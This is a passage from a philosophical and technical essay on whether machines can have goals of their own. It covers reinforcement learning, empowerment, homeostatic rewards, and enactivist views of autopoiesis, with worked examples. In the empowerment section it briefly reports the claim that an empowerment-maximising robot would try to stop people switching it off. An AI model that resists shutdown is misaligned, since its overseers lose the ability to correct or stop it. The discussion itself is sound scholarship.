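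*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests and connects it with an agent's "own intrinsic drive". But its games require a player to work out an aim that someone else has built in, and every model receives an official prompt stating that its goal is to win. Working out an aim does not require wanting it, as when a detective works out what a burglar was after. Astra could have used its notes equally well to lose quickly, and Puppy could have used its knowledge of its gaits to fall over. Freeman's rabbit cannot be redirected so easily, because it sniffs for carrots out of hunger and learns from whatever relieves that hunger. Dreyfus includes hunger in his list of what a programmer would have to supply, but he does not explain how to supply it.

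## Giving an agent goals and needs of its own

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to make a machine pursue something. A program called an agent chooses an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its choices so as to collect more reward over time. Later rewards normally count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent learns to maximise

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

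where *r*₀ is the next reward, *r*₁ is the one after it, and so on. A programmer who rewarded a robot for recharging could make it search for sockets as persistently as a hungry rabbit sniffs for carrots.

### Two questions about success

Richard Sutton, who described Dyna in 1990, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) compare reinforcement learning with the enactive approach by asking whether the agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses comes from the agent itself or from somebody else.

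A program that learns to label photographs depends on people to supply the correct labels, and without them it cannot tell whether an answer was good. A thermostat is slightly better at telling how well things are going, since it measures how far the room is from the target temperature, but it measures only the current gap. A reinforcement learning agent can also judge an action by its likely consequences.

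Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it serves a cup of tea. With practice, it learns to estimate how much reward it can expect from each stage of the job, say 5 when the kettle is empty and 8 when the kettle is full. When it fills the kettle, it compares the two estimates:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(full) − *V*(empty) = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2.

The result is positive, so the robot registers an improvement although it has not yet received a reward. If it then spills the water, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5, so the robot registers the mistake without being told. But someone else decided that tea should earn a reward. Rafiee and Sutton therefore argue that reinforcement learning lets an agent evaluate itself but does not give it standards of its own.

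They put language models in the same class as the photograph program, because the models learn by imitating human text. This fits recent models less well, because developers now also train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such a model can detect an error halfway through a proof and go back to correct it. But the developers still decide that a correct proof earns a reward, so the answer to the second question is the same.

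### Rewards for learning

One way to reduce the designer's role is to reward an agent for learning, whatever it learns about. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own sake, as a child does when she stacks blocks without being asked. In machine learning, the term covers rewards that a program computes from its own experience, without reference to an assigned task. A programmer still writes the reward formula, so a program can have intrinsic motivation in this sense without having intrinsic goals, meaning goals that arise from its own organisation.

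The simplest formula rewards an agent for surprise, measured by how badly it predicts what it will sense next. Its weakness is that some things stay surprising forever. Nobody can predict the next frame of static on a badly tuned television, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching the static and learn nothing.

In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner avoided this by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls:

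*r*(*t*) = *E*(*t* − τ) − *E*(*t*),

where *E* is the agent's recent average error in one kind of activity and τ is a fixed interval. Imagine a robot that can watch a blank wall, watch static or bat a ball. Its error stays at 0 for the wall and at 50 for the static, but falls from 40 to 30 for the ball. The wall and the static earn it nothing, while the ball earns it 10. Once the robot can predict the ball as well as it ever will, that reward also disappears and it moves on to something else.

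Oudeyer and his colleagues tried this with a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat. The mat held a toy the dog could bite, a toy it could bat and a second robot that answered its calls. The dog first moved more or less at random, then concentrated on particular movements, and later tried them on the objects they suited. The researchers had not programmed this order, but they had chosen the movements, the toys and the measure of progress.

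Other agents set their own targets. In a method that Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot arm might try to push a puck to a marked spot and miss by ten centimetres. The program records the attempt twice, as a failure to reach the marked spot and as a success in reaching the place where the puck stopped. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as a way of discovering goals, since it expands what counts as an achievement. The expansion is modest, because every goal is a position on a table and the designer decided in advance that goals would be positions.

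In 2020, Cédric Colas and colleagues described an agent that went further by making up some of its own goals. A simulated partner told it in short sentences what it had just done, and the agent recombined the words into descriptions of things it had never done, then practised those too. Some of the new goals made no sense, but pursuing them still led the agent to explore. Its designers had not listed these goals, so they were the agent's own roughly as much as a school project is a pupil's own when the teacher has told everyone to choose a topic. But the pupil may also come to care about her topic and be upset when the project goes badly, while the agent loses only a chance of further reward when it abandons a goal.

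### Keeping options open

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent can influence what it will sense next. For an agent in state *s*,

*Emp*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of [ *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*) ].

Here *p*(*a*) gives the probability of choosing each action *A*, *S*′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and *H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if many different results could follow, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference between them is the information that the action carries about the result. Empowerment is the largest difference that any choice of *p*(*a*) can produce.

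For example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and each action always has the same effect. The second term is then zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is. It can then reach only three cells, counting its own, so empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

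If the agent in the corner chose all five actions equally often, it would stay in place three times out of five, and the information would be only 1.37 bits. To reach the maximum of 1.58 bits, it would have to make the three results equally likely. These probabilities only measure the agent's options, and it need not follow them when it acts. An empowerment-maximising agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could reach and heads for the state where it is highest.

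With a horizon of one step, every cell that does not touch a wall has the same value, so the agent has no reason to move away from a wall until it touches one. A horizon of two steps corrects this. An agent far from any wall can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits, while an agent in the second row from a wall can reach 12, which gives 3.58 bits.

Such an agent is not drawn to television static, because its actions do not affect the static. It would be drawn to a remote control, however. If each of 100 buttons brought up a different channel, the agent would have log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of empowerment, far more than in the open cell. Empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable results the agent can produce, so a choice among 100 channels counts for more than a choice between food and poison.

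In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge regard this indifference to content as a merit because a designer does not have to tell the agent which sensations are good. They assess empowerment against two principles that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009: an enactive agent must produce its own identity, and it must regulate its interactions to remain viable.

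They concede that maximising empowerment cannot make an agent's existence precarious, meaning that its processes would stop if the rest of the system ceased to sustain them. But they argue that an agent whose existence is already precarious can use empowerment as a guide to staying alive. It needs energy and materials, and to get them it must be able to act and to sense the results. If its empowerment falls to zero, it can no longer rescue itself. They therefore treat zero empowerment as the boundary of viability and offer it as a definition of death. This definition covers a robot that is switched off with a full battery, which a measure of energy alone would miss. They add that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

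Empowerment also gives an agent a graded standard, whereas its body is only either working or not working. Guckelsberger and Salge imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a wind. It is equally intact in the middle and at the edge, but at the edge it is more likely to be blown off and lose its power to act. In a simulation that Guckelsberger and Polani published in 2014, agents that maximised empowerment survived even when energy was very scarce. Nobody had to program them to treat death as bad, because a dead agent has no options and so no empowerment.

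This result is ingenious, but zero empowerment is a doubtful definition of death. A patient under a general anaesthetic can do nothing, yet her body is keeping itself alive. Guckelsberger and Salge could measure empowerment over several hours to count her actions after waking. But a robot bolted into a crate beside a reliable charger would still have zero empowerment. They would have to say that it is dead from its own point of view because it depends on outside help, and the same would then be true of a newborn baby.

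Guckelsberger and Salge make the larger claim that empowerment, in an agent with a precarious existence, gives features of the world "genuine relevance". This claim depends mostly on the precarious existence, because a bacterium has something to lose whether or not it maximises empowerment, and the agent on the grid has nothing to lose even in the corner. They acknowledge that the measure does not emerge from the agent, but they consider it intrinsic enough for Froese and Ziemke's purposes.

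### Hunger as a number

Animals do not seek food merely to learn about it or to keep their options open. They have to keep variables such as blood sugar, water and temperature within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from this requirement. Each variable *h*ᵢ has a set point *s*ᵢ, its best value, and the animal's drive *D* is its overall distance from the set points:

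*D* = ( Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ )¹ᐟᵐ.

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive,

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after).

If *n* and *m* are both 2, *D* is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an animal has set points of 100 for both energy and water, and finds food worth 20 units of energy. The reward depends on the animal's condition when it eats.

| Energy | Water | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
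|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| 80 | 90 | 22.4 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| 60 | 60 | 56.6 | 44.7 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 90 | 10.0 | 22.4 | −12.4 |

Food is more rewarding the hungrier an animal is, less rewarding the thirstier it is, and punishing once the animal has enough energy. A programmer would have to add each of these effects separately to an ordinary reward for eating.

Other values of *n* and *m* make the animal cautious. If *n* is 4, *m* is 2, and energy is the only variable, an animal 40 units short of energy has a drive of 40² = 1,600. A guaranteed meal of 20 units would reduce the drive to 400, a reward of 1,200. A coin toss between 40 units and nothing offers the same amount of food on average, but an average reward of only 800. With the straight-line distance, the two options would have the same average reward.

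Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its total deviation from the set points, provided it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the difference between the first drive and the last, whatever happened in between. Suppose an animal's drive is 40. One course of action reduces it to 0 and keeps it there, while another raises it to 80 before reducing it to 0. Both earn 40 in total, although the second could kill the animal. If γ is 0.9, the first still earns 40, but the second earns −40 + 0.9 × 80 = 32. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this is one reason animals discount rewards.

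The theory also covers actions that an animal takes before it needs anything. In an older experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with 500 simulated agents, which learned to warm up at the signal because doing so reduced the later deviation from normal temperature.

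A reviewer for eLife, the journal that published the theory, objected that overeating and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal estimates the value of food from its taste, before digestion has changed its internal state, and that very tasty food can distort the estimate. This plausibly explains why someone might eat a whole packet of biscuits after dinner. It also means that the brain acts on an estimate of need rather than on need itself, much as *E. coli* swims towards chemicals that bind to its receptors whether or not they are food.

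### Agents that forage and plan

Homeostatic reward can produce complicated behaviour from a short formula. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, trained a simulated body using only rewards computed from its internal state. The agent learned to control its movements through continuous motor commands because it could not otherwise reach what its body needed. Rewarding a fall in drive worked better than the other homeostatic rewards that researchers had proposed. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that, in this work, a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. Such a reward is the same for a tenth meal as for the first, so it gives an agent no reason to stop eating and look for water.

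Scarcity makes such agents plan. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes simulated agents whose internal variables decay over time and which must balance their needs against the cost of moving. When resources were sparse, the agents stocked up, although nobody had rewarded them for hoarding.

Needs can also conflict. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, in which the body lets one variable get worse in order to restore another. The paper also discusses work by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learning program and let the programs compete to choose the next action, instead of combining the needs into one number. In complex environments, this arrangement performed better than a single learner.

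A homeostatic agent might also keep learning after its training ends. Most networks then have fixed connections and no longer receive a reward signal. But a homeostatic agent can still sense its own energy, and it can treat a rise in energy as a sign that its last action was beneficial. Yoshida (2025) proposed that an agent with a memory could use this signal to keep adapting, and examined the idea in a simulation where an agent chooses among options whose rewards change. If he is right, internal senses would make an agent less dependent on its trainers, even though they chose its original reward.

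### Networks that can lose the ability to learn

In most of these simulations, "energy" is a number that the program stores, and the program runs equally well whether that number is 100 or 1. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object that earlier homeostatic systems were built from the outside in and were never made vulnerable. They wanted a network whose functioning depended on what it was processing.

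Their network classifies pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. Some pictures also raise its learning rate, and others lower it. The learning rate determines how much the network's connections change after each error, so the network has to recognise the pictures correctly to regulate its own ability to learn. If it misreads too many, it may become unable to correct its mistakes.

This vulnerability offers little advantage in a stable world, so Man and his colleagues kept swapping the labels, making the right answer for one kind of picture the right answer for another. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. A failing network has to forget quickly, and tying its learning rate to its success lets it do so.

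An engineer might get much of this benefit from a rule that raises the learning rate whenever errors increase, without referring to needs. But the complaint about variables that a programmer merely calls "energy" applies less here, because the learning rate affects the network whatever it is called. Still, if the rate fell to zero, the network would lose only its ability to learn. Its connections would remain in memory, and a technician could restore learning by typing in a new number.

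Other researchers want a robot to monitor the condition of its actual machinery. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* lists a supply of energy, intact sensors and a suitable motor temperature as a robot's equivalents of physiological needs. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, sets out what an artificial version of interoception, the sensing of one's own internal state, would require. A fuel gauge that only displays a number would not count, because the reading must affect what the machine does. He gives four requirements that engineers could measure:

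- The agent keeps estimates of internal variables such as energy, load or uncertainty.
- It keeps those variables within limits when something disturbs them.
- It changes how it learns or explores as its uncertainty changes.
- It changes its immediate goals when its internal state gets worse.

He leaves open whether a deteriorating agent should become more cautious or search more widely. Either can be sensible, since a walker running out of water may do best to sit in the shade or to look for a stream.

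For ordinary tasks, Candia-Rivera suggests subtracting an internal cost *c* from the reward for the job,

*r* = *r*(task) − λ*c*,

where λ sets how much the internal state counts. He says this may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal damage. The formula alone does not guarantee that. If λ is 1, a robot that earns 60 for a delivery while overheating its motors at a cost of 50 still gains 10, so it will learn to overheat them. His fuller design adds limits that take priority over exploration, and a robot would need something of that kind to protect itself from its own job.

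Kadambi and colleagues made a similar proposal for language models. Candia-Rivera says more explicitly that artificial systems "do not possess existential concern or lived significance", and he uses "meaning" only for engineered forms of relevance. His framework is a plan for sturdier machines, and a machine could meet all four requirements without anything mattering to it.

### Who chose the drive?

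However elaborate these systems are, a designer chose what they pursue. Oudeyer and his colleagues chose to reward learning progress, Klyubin and his colleagues chose control, and whoever builds a homeostatic agent chooses its set points. Suppose the designer of the animal in the table changed only its energy set point, from 100 to 20. At energy 60 and water 90, the same food would now give a reward of −19.6 instead of 18.9. The agent would learn to avoid food as efficiently as it had learned to find it, and this would not damage the agent if its energy were only a stored number.

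Specialists disagree about whether a homeostatic drive is intrinsic or extrinsic. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) treats homeostasis as an intrinsic and obligatory motivation of all living creatures, while *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* proposes it as a general "extrinsic motivation" for artificial agents. The first description suits an animal that cannot exist without regulating itself, while the second suits a learning program whose reward comes from a simulated body that somebody else specified.

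Defenders of artificial purposes can reply that evolution gave us our hunger, and we still regard it as ours. An engineer, like evolution, can also leave much of an agent's behaviour unspecified. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues argue that genes must leave behaviour underspecified so that an animal's sense of what is good or bad for it can shape its responses as it learns. Yoshida's agents likewise received a measure of how they were doing and had to discover how to walk and where to find food.

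Unlike evolution, an engineer chooses a robot's goals intentionally, and can change its reward later. Neither fact seems enough to make the goals belong to the engineer instead of the robot. If parents could select an embryo for its love of music, their daughter would still practise the cello because she loved it. And if a doctor reduces a patient's appetite with a drug, the reduced appetite is still the patient's.

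People can also add goals that evolution did not give them. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that money works like food, with a person's financial target as the set point. A woman who decides to save £10,000 for a boat has set that target herself, and may lower it if she loses her job. Colas's agent does something comparable when it makes up a goal from words, but it has no further purpose, such as her wish for a boat, by which to judge whether the goal was worth having.

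Enactive theorists can accept all these points about origins, because their objection concerns what happens when the agent fails. Guckelsberger and Salge trace it to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that an artefact can continue to exist without doing anything, while a living thing exists only through its activity. An animal that stops regulating its energy soon dies. When a simulated agent runs out of energy, the program typically ends the trial, resets the energy and starts another trial with the same network. The agent may even learn from the failure, so a simulated forager can starve thousands of times before it forages well, whereas an animal can't learn from starving to death.

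This difference is real, and it would remain even if both sets of drives had the same origin. But it does not follow that a goal belongs to an agent only if failure destroys the agent. The woman saving for a boat will not die without one. The female tick dies after she succeeds in laying her eggs. Evolution, rather than her own survival, explains why she lays them.

The possibility of being destroyed does not by itself give a machine needs of its own. Some phones erase their contents after ten wrong passcodes, but nobody thinks the correct passcode therefore matters to the phone. An engineer could similarly make a robot wipe its memory whenever its battery ran flat. The robot would then have something to lose, but only because of an added part that could be removed without affecting how the rest worked. Enactive theorists reply that a cell has no such part, because the reactions that take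 in sugar also depend on that sugar and build the membrane that keeps them together.

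## Self-maintenance as the source of purpose

Some philosophers and biologists think purpose comes from the way a cell's reactions sustain one another. In their view, a being that must keep producing itself has a stake in what happens, and this gives the things around it value.

### From Kant's tree to Jonas's metabolism

*Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) traces the argument back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 called an organism a natural purpose, "both cause and effect of itself". His example was a tree, which comes from other trees and produces more of them, turns what it takes in into its own substance, and has leaves and a trunk that depend on each other. The parts of a watch also serve one another, since the spring turns the wheels and the wheels turn the hands. But no wheel produces another wheel, and a watch that loses one can't grow a replacement. Uexküll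 added that a watchmaker has to make the parts before assembling them, whereas a newt develops outwards from a single cell.

Kant thought people had to judge organisms, such as trees, as if they had purposes, because nobody would ever explain in purely mechanical terms how the parts of an organism produce one another. He did not conclude that organisms really have purposes.

Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger, extended the argument in his criticism of cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. Its founders had called some machines purposeful, such as a torpedo that uses signals from its target to correct its course. Jonas replied that sensing and steering do not amount to a purpose unless something between them cares about the result. He traced this concern to metabolism, since an organism must keep going, "because to be going is its very existence".

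A dog constantly replaces the material of its body, so it is free of any particular batch of atoms, but it must always find more. Jonas called this condition needful freedom. He thought it gives the dog a self that it has to maintain, and makes some events good or bad for it. A bronze statue consists of the same metal from year to year and needs nothing. Rain wears it away, but the statue does nothing to stay in existence, so the damage is bad only for people who like it.

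If a being must act to exist, it does not logically follow that it is concerned to exist. Froese and Ziemke concede this and ask readers to judge the claim by how well it fits the rest of the theory. Jonas could also appeal to our own case, since we are organisms and know from hunger what need is like. That is fairly good evidence about dogs, which resemble us in many ways, but much weaker evidence about bacteria.

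In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela combined Kant's idea with Jonas's. They thought biology could now explain the circular causation that Kant could not, so purposes could be real features of organisms and not merely our way of judging them. They argued that because a cell exists only as long as its own processes keep producing it, whether something helps or stops those processes matters to the cell itself. Varela had changed his mind since the 1970s, when he and Humberto Maturana described living things as machines without purposes.

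### A cell on a grid

The biological part of the argument rests on autopoiesis, the organisation of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary. A cell is such a system, unlike a car factory, which produces cars rather than its own parts. Inside the cell, a network of reactions makes enzymes and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react, and it would decay without them.

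This mutual dependence makes the system precarious. The system also repairs the parts that carry out its repairs. A cell, for example, replaces the enzymes that do the replacing, unlike a thermostat, which can keep a room at a steady temperature but cannot mend its own switch.

The grid model that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974 reduces this arrangement to three kinds of particle, which move about at random. Some are substrate (*S*), some are links (*L*), and at least one is a catalyst (*K*). They follow these rules:

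- Production: two substrate particles near a catalyst combine into a link, *K* + 2*S* → *K* + *L*.
- Bonding: a link can join up with two others, so links form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Decay: a link occasionally breaks down into substrate, *L* → 2*S*.

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but loose links and catalysts cannot. When a chain has closed into a ring around a catalyst, substrate drifts in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the ring traps them inside. When a link in the ring decays, a loose link can drift into the gap and close it. A ring of 16 links, each with a 1% chance of decaying at any step, loses a link about every six steps, so the catalyst must make replacements at least that fast.

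When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the program in 1997 from its published description, it did not work properly. The loose links inside the ring bonded into chains and could no longer move to gaps that opened. McMullin and Varela then found a rule in the original code that the 1974 paper had left out. The rule stopped loose links from bonding near an existing chain, which kept them free to carry out repairs. With this rule restored, the ring mended itself again.

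The missing rule shows that self-repair requires more than production, bonding and decay. This does not discredit the model, since real cells also rely on chemical properties they did not create, such as the tendency of fatty molecules to form sheets in water. A more serious shortcoming is that the catalyst never decays and no rule produces it. The ring renews its boundary but not the component on which all renewal depends, so strictly speaking the model does not meet the definition it was meant to illustrate.

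### Better and worse

Weber and Varela's argument has a gap that even a perfect model of autopoiesis would not close. Di Paolo (2005) pointed out in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that a system either produces itself or does not, so autopoiesis provides only the standard that the system should not be destroyed. Every event short of destruction meets that standard equally well. A well-fed bacterium and one that will starve in ten minutes both meet it, because both are producing themselves now. Once the second has starved, it no longer exists, so things cannot be going badly for it.

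To explain how things can go better or worse for a living system, Di Paolo added a requirement, adaptivity. Any organism can survive within a certain range of conditions. An adaptive system can register whether it is moving towards or away from the edge of that range, at least when it is near the edge. If it is moving towards the edge, it acts to slow or reverse the movement.

Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy reserve falls to 10 units. Two bacteria each have 30 units, but one is losing 2 units a minute and the other is gaining 2. The first will die in ten minutes unless it does something. To be adaptive, it must respond to this loss, for example by swimming somewhere else. A hard shell that let it survive on 5 units would make it more robust but not adaptive, because the shell would protect it without detecting any danger.

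*E. coli* shows how a cell can respond to a direction of change with very simple equipment. It can't steer. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and delays the next tumble if the concentration is rising. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, for two seconds when the sugar is increasing and one second when it is decreasing. One run up the gradient and one run down take it 40 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it gradually moves towards the sugar even though each new direction is random.

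This is the standard example of sense-making, but it fits Di Paolo's definition imperfectly. The receptors for sugar respond to molecules outside the cell, whether or not the cell is short of energy. *E. coli* also has a receptor called Aer, which responds to changes in the cell's own energy production. A cell guided by Aer fits the definition better, because its movements depend on the state of its metabolism. Froese and Ziemke similarly argue that an adaptive system needs no independent knowledge of its surroundings, since it can monitor the effort it takes to compensate for them.

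### A robot that recharges itself

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions that a system must satisfy to be an agent:

- Individuality: the system's own activity marks it off from its surroundings, so nobody else has to decide where it begins and ends.
- Asymmetry: the system is at least sometimes the source of what passes between it and its surroundings. A leaf in the wind does not meet this condition, but a gull that tilts its wings to use the same wind does.
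- Normativity: the system regulates its interactions by a standard of its own, at which it can succeed or fail. A tremor starts in a person's own body, but she is not trying to achieve anything by it.

On the last condition, Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) observe in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following* that we can describe a bacterium as failing to climb a sugar gradient, but that it makes little sense to describe a planet as failing.

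A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger meets the condition of asymmetry quite well, because it starts the journey itself and changes course when a chair is in the way. But if it doesn't reach the charger, that is a failure only by the manufacturer's standard. Its individuality also comes from the manufacturer, which made the casing that clearly separates the robot from the carpet. Nothing the robot does maintains that casing.

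In 2004, Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed a weaker requirement, that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit of viability. Their example was a robot that moves around on a table and must neither stop nor fall off the edge. Froese and Ziemke object that if an experimenter added the rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table, then by this definition it would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, though nothing about the robot would have changed. They conclude that a limit can give a system a standpoint only if the system's own activity creates that limit.

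They also agree with Jonas that a robot's ability to sit undamaged with a flat battery separates it from living things. But some living things can also stop and restart. A tardigrade, a tiny animal, can dry out until its metabolism all but stops, then revive years later when it gets wet. Clinics implant human embryos that have been frozen for years. An enactivist can answer that nothing matters to a dried tardigrade until it revives. But then being able to stop safely doesn't show that nothing matters to a robot while it is running. The enactivist has to rely instead on a difference in what the two do when active, namely that the revived tardigrade rebuilds its own tissues while the recharged robot only wears out its parts.

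Rebuilding oneself is also a matter of degree. A patient on dialysis depends on a machine and a hospital to clean her blood, and nobody thinks this gives her less of a stake in her life. The robot is at the far end of this scale, because people make and replace all its parts.

### What an engineer would have to arrange

Froese and Ziemke intend their two principles, a self-produced identity and regulation to stay viable, as a guide for engineers.

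Engineers have made more progress with regulation. In 2000 Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce simulated robots that approached lights while keeping each simulated neuron's activity within a set range. If a neuron's activity left that range, its incoming connections changed until the activity returned. He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which made them turn away from lights. The swap pushed neurons out of their range, so their connections changed, and some of the robots eventually approached lights again, although they had never had swapped sensors during their evolution. But Di Paolo had chosen the range, and leaving it would not have harmed the robots. The neurons' activity could also have returned to the range while a robot was still avoiding the light.

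EcoBot-II, a robot that Chris Melhuish and colleagues built in Bristol, ran on electricity from microbes that digested unrefined biological matter. The microbes could die, so the robot's energy supply was more precarious than a battery. If they died, the robot would stop but remain intact, even though a robot that eats may seem closer to generating its own identity. Melhuish's group called the arrangement a symbiosis between microbes and a robot, and Froese and Ziemke agree that only the microbes have a metabolism.

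They then imagine a successor that finds all its own food. Its foraging would keep the microbes alive, the microbes would power its foraging, and both processes could fail. They suggest that the self-maintaining thing might then be this pattern of activity, which would include part of the surroundings, rather than the robot's body. They admit that nobody knows how to identify such a pattern when it has no membrane around it.

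Froese and Ziemke say that to satisfy the principle of identity, an engineer must arrange conditions in which an agent forms itself, rather than assemble the agent. This would be more like filling a tank with chemicals from which a cell might emerge than like soldering a circuit. Artificial evolution would not satisfy the principle either, because a programmer must specify the individuals before a program can select among them. They even require that the designer have "no direct influence at all" on the agent.

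This demand seems too strong. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The researchers had directly influenced that cell, yet it metabolised like any other bacterium. If purpose comes from self-maintenance, it should depend on whether a system maintains itself now, regardless of who put it together. Enactivists have to accept this if they want to answer the argument that evolution, too, gave us our goals from outside.

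Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki extended the 1974 model in a simulation that was the closest thing to a self-made agent Froese and Ziemke found. They let links enter and leave the membrane and shift to neighbouring squares, so the whole cell could move. In a uniform solution, the cell wandered at random. When one side had more substrate, the cell drifted towards it because the membrane broke and mended more often on the opposite side. Round cells followed the gradient faster than spiky ones.

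The simulation has no rule that makes the cell look for substrate, and Froese and Ziemke regard the cell as a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own. But the cell moves the same way whether it is thriving or about to fall apart, so it isn't adaptive, and they hold that sense-making requires adaptivity. They suggest letting the cell control how quickly links leave its membrane, which would let it change its shape and therefore its response to the gradient. In 2009 they knew of no artificial system that satisfied both principles. Even if the simulated cell satisfied them, people would still disagree about whether a simulated organism is an organism.

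### Circles and candle flames

In *Living systems*, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that the theory of autopoiesis never justified talk of purposes. Both sides accept that sensorimotor coupling forms a closed loop through the animal and its surroundings. Evan Thompson holds that such loops create a self and a world towards which that self is directed. Villalobos and Ward answer that a loop, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere. An observer can call one stretch of the loop the animal and another its environment, but nothing in the loop itself makes one stretch the target of the rest. Maturana had drawn the same conclusion, and denied that a living system, in its own operation, has an inside and an outside.

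Thompson also relies on the fact that a bacterium responds to some features of its surroundings and not to others. Villalobos and Ward compare the bacterium to a candle flame, which needs oxygen but not argon to keep burning, yet nobody says that the flame seeks or values oxygen. They allow that a closed loop and a selective response might together produce a purpose even though neither does alone, but they think enactivists need to explain how.

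Their criticism mostly concerns loops of sensing and moving, and they explicitly set adaptivity aside. An enactivist can therefore reply that a flame does nothing when it runs out of oxygen, whereas a starving bacterium may swim away. This reply is reasonable, but a small change to the example weakens it. In many gas boilers, a pilot flame heats a sensor whose current holds open the valve that supplies the flame with gas, so the flame maintains its own supply. An engineer could add a control that opened the valve further whenever the flame grew weak. The system would then detect and correct a drift towards breakdown, but gas would still not matter to it.

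The enactivist can point out that the flame did not make the valve, whereas a bacterium makes its own receptors and flagella. This difference explains why we treat the bacterium as one thing and the boiler as an assembly, but it may not explain why sugar should matter to the bacterium. Villalobos and Ward accept that talk of purposes in living things might be justified on other grounds, and Jonas's appeal to our own experience of need is the obvious candidate. But if the argument depends on that experience, self-production alone cannot show that a cell has a purpose, and an engineer who built a self-producing machine could not be sure that the machine had one.

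### Organisms that depend on others

In *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, Reynolds and Baedke (2025) question the idea that organisms make themselves (autopoiesis). They argue that research on metabolism and on microbes living in other organisms draws attention to dependence and symbiosis instead, and that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoiesis.

Froese and Ziemke mention *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, as a real organism that maintains itself while doing very little, because the medium around it hardly changes. But that medium is a living aphid, which forages for both of them. The aphid feeds on plant sap, and *Buchnera* makes several amino acids that the aphid needs and the sap lacks. *Buchnera* has lost so many genes that it can't survive anywhere else.

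Enactivists can reply that self-production never meant self-sufficiency, and that Jonas made need as important as freedom. They can also draw the boundary around the aphid and its bacteria together, since the processes of each help sustain the other. This preserves the definition but makes it harder to say that an organism's own activity determines its boundary. The aphid, its bacteria and the pair together could each count as having a stake in the next meal of sap.

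If an aphid can rely on a symbiotic organism for part of its chemistry and still have needs, then depending on microbes or a repair shop does not by itself rule out a robot having needs. The robot would still have to do some of its own maintenance, as the aphid does when it grows new tissue.

### Values that outrun survival

Organisms also do things that kill them. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Some bacteria shut themselves down when a virus infects them, before the virus can multiply, which protects nearby bacteria. If things are good for a cell because they keep it going, this response is bad for the cell, even though it comes from the cell's own organisation, just as swimming towards sugar does.

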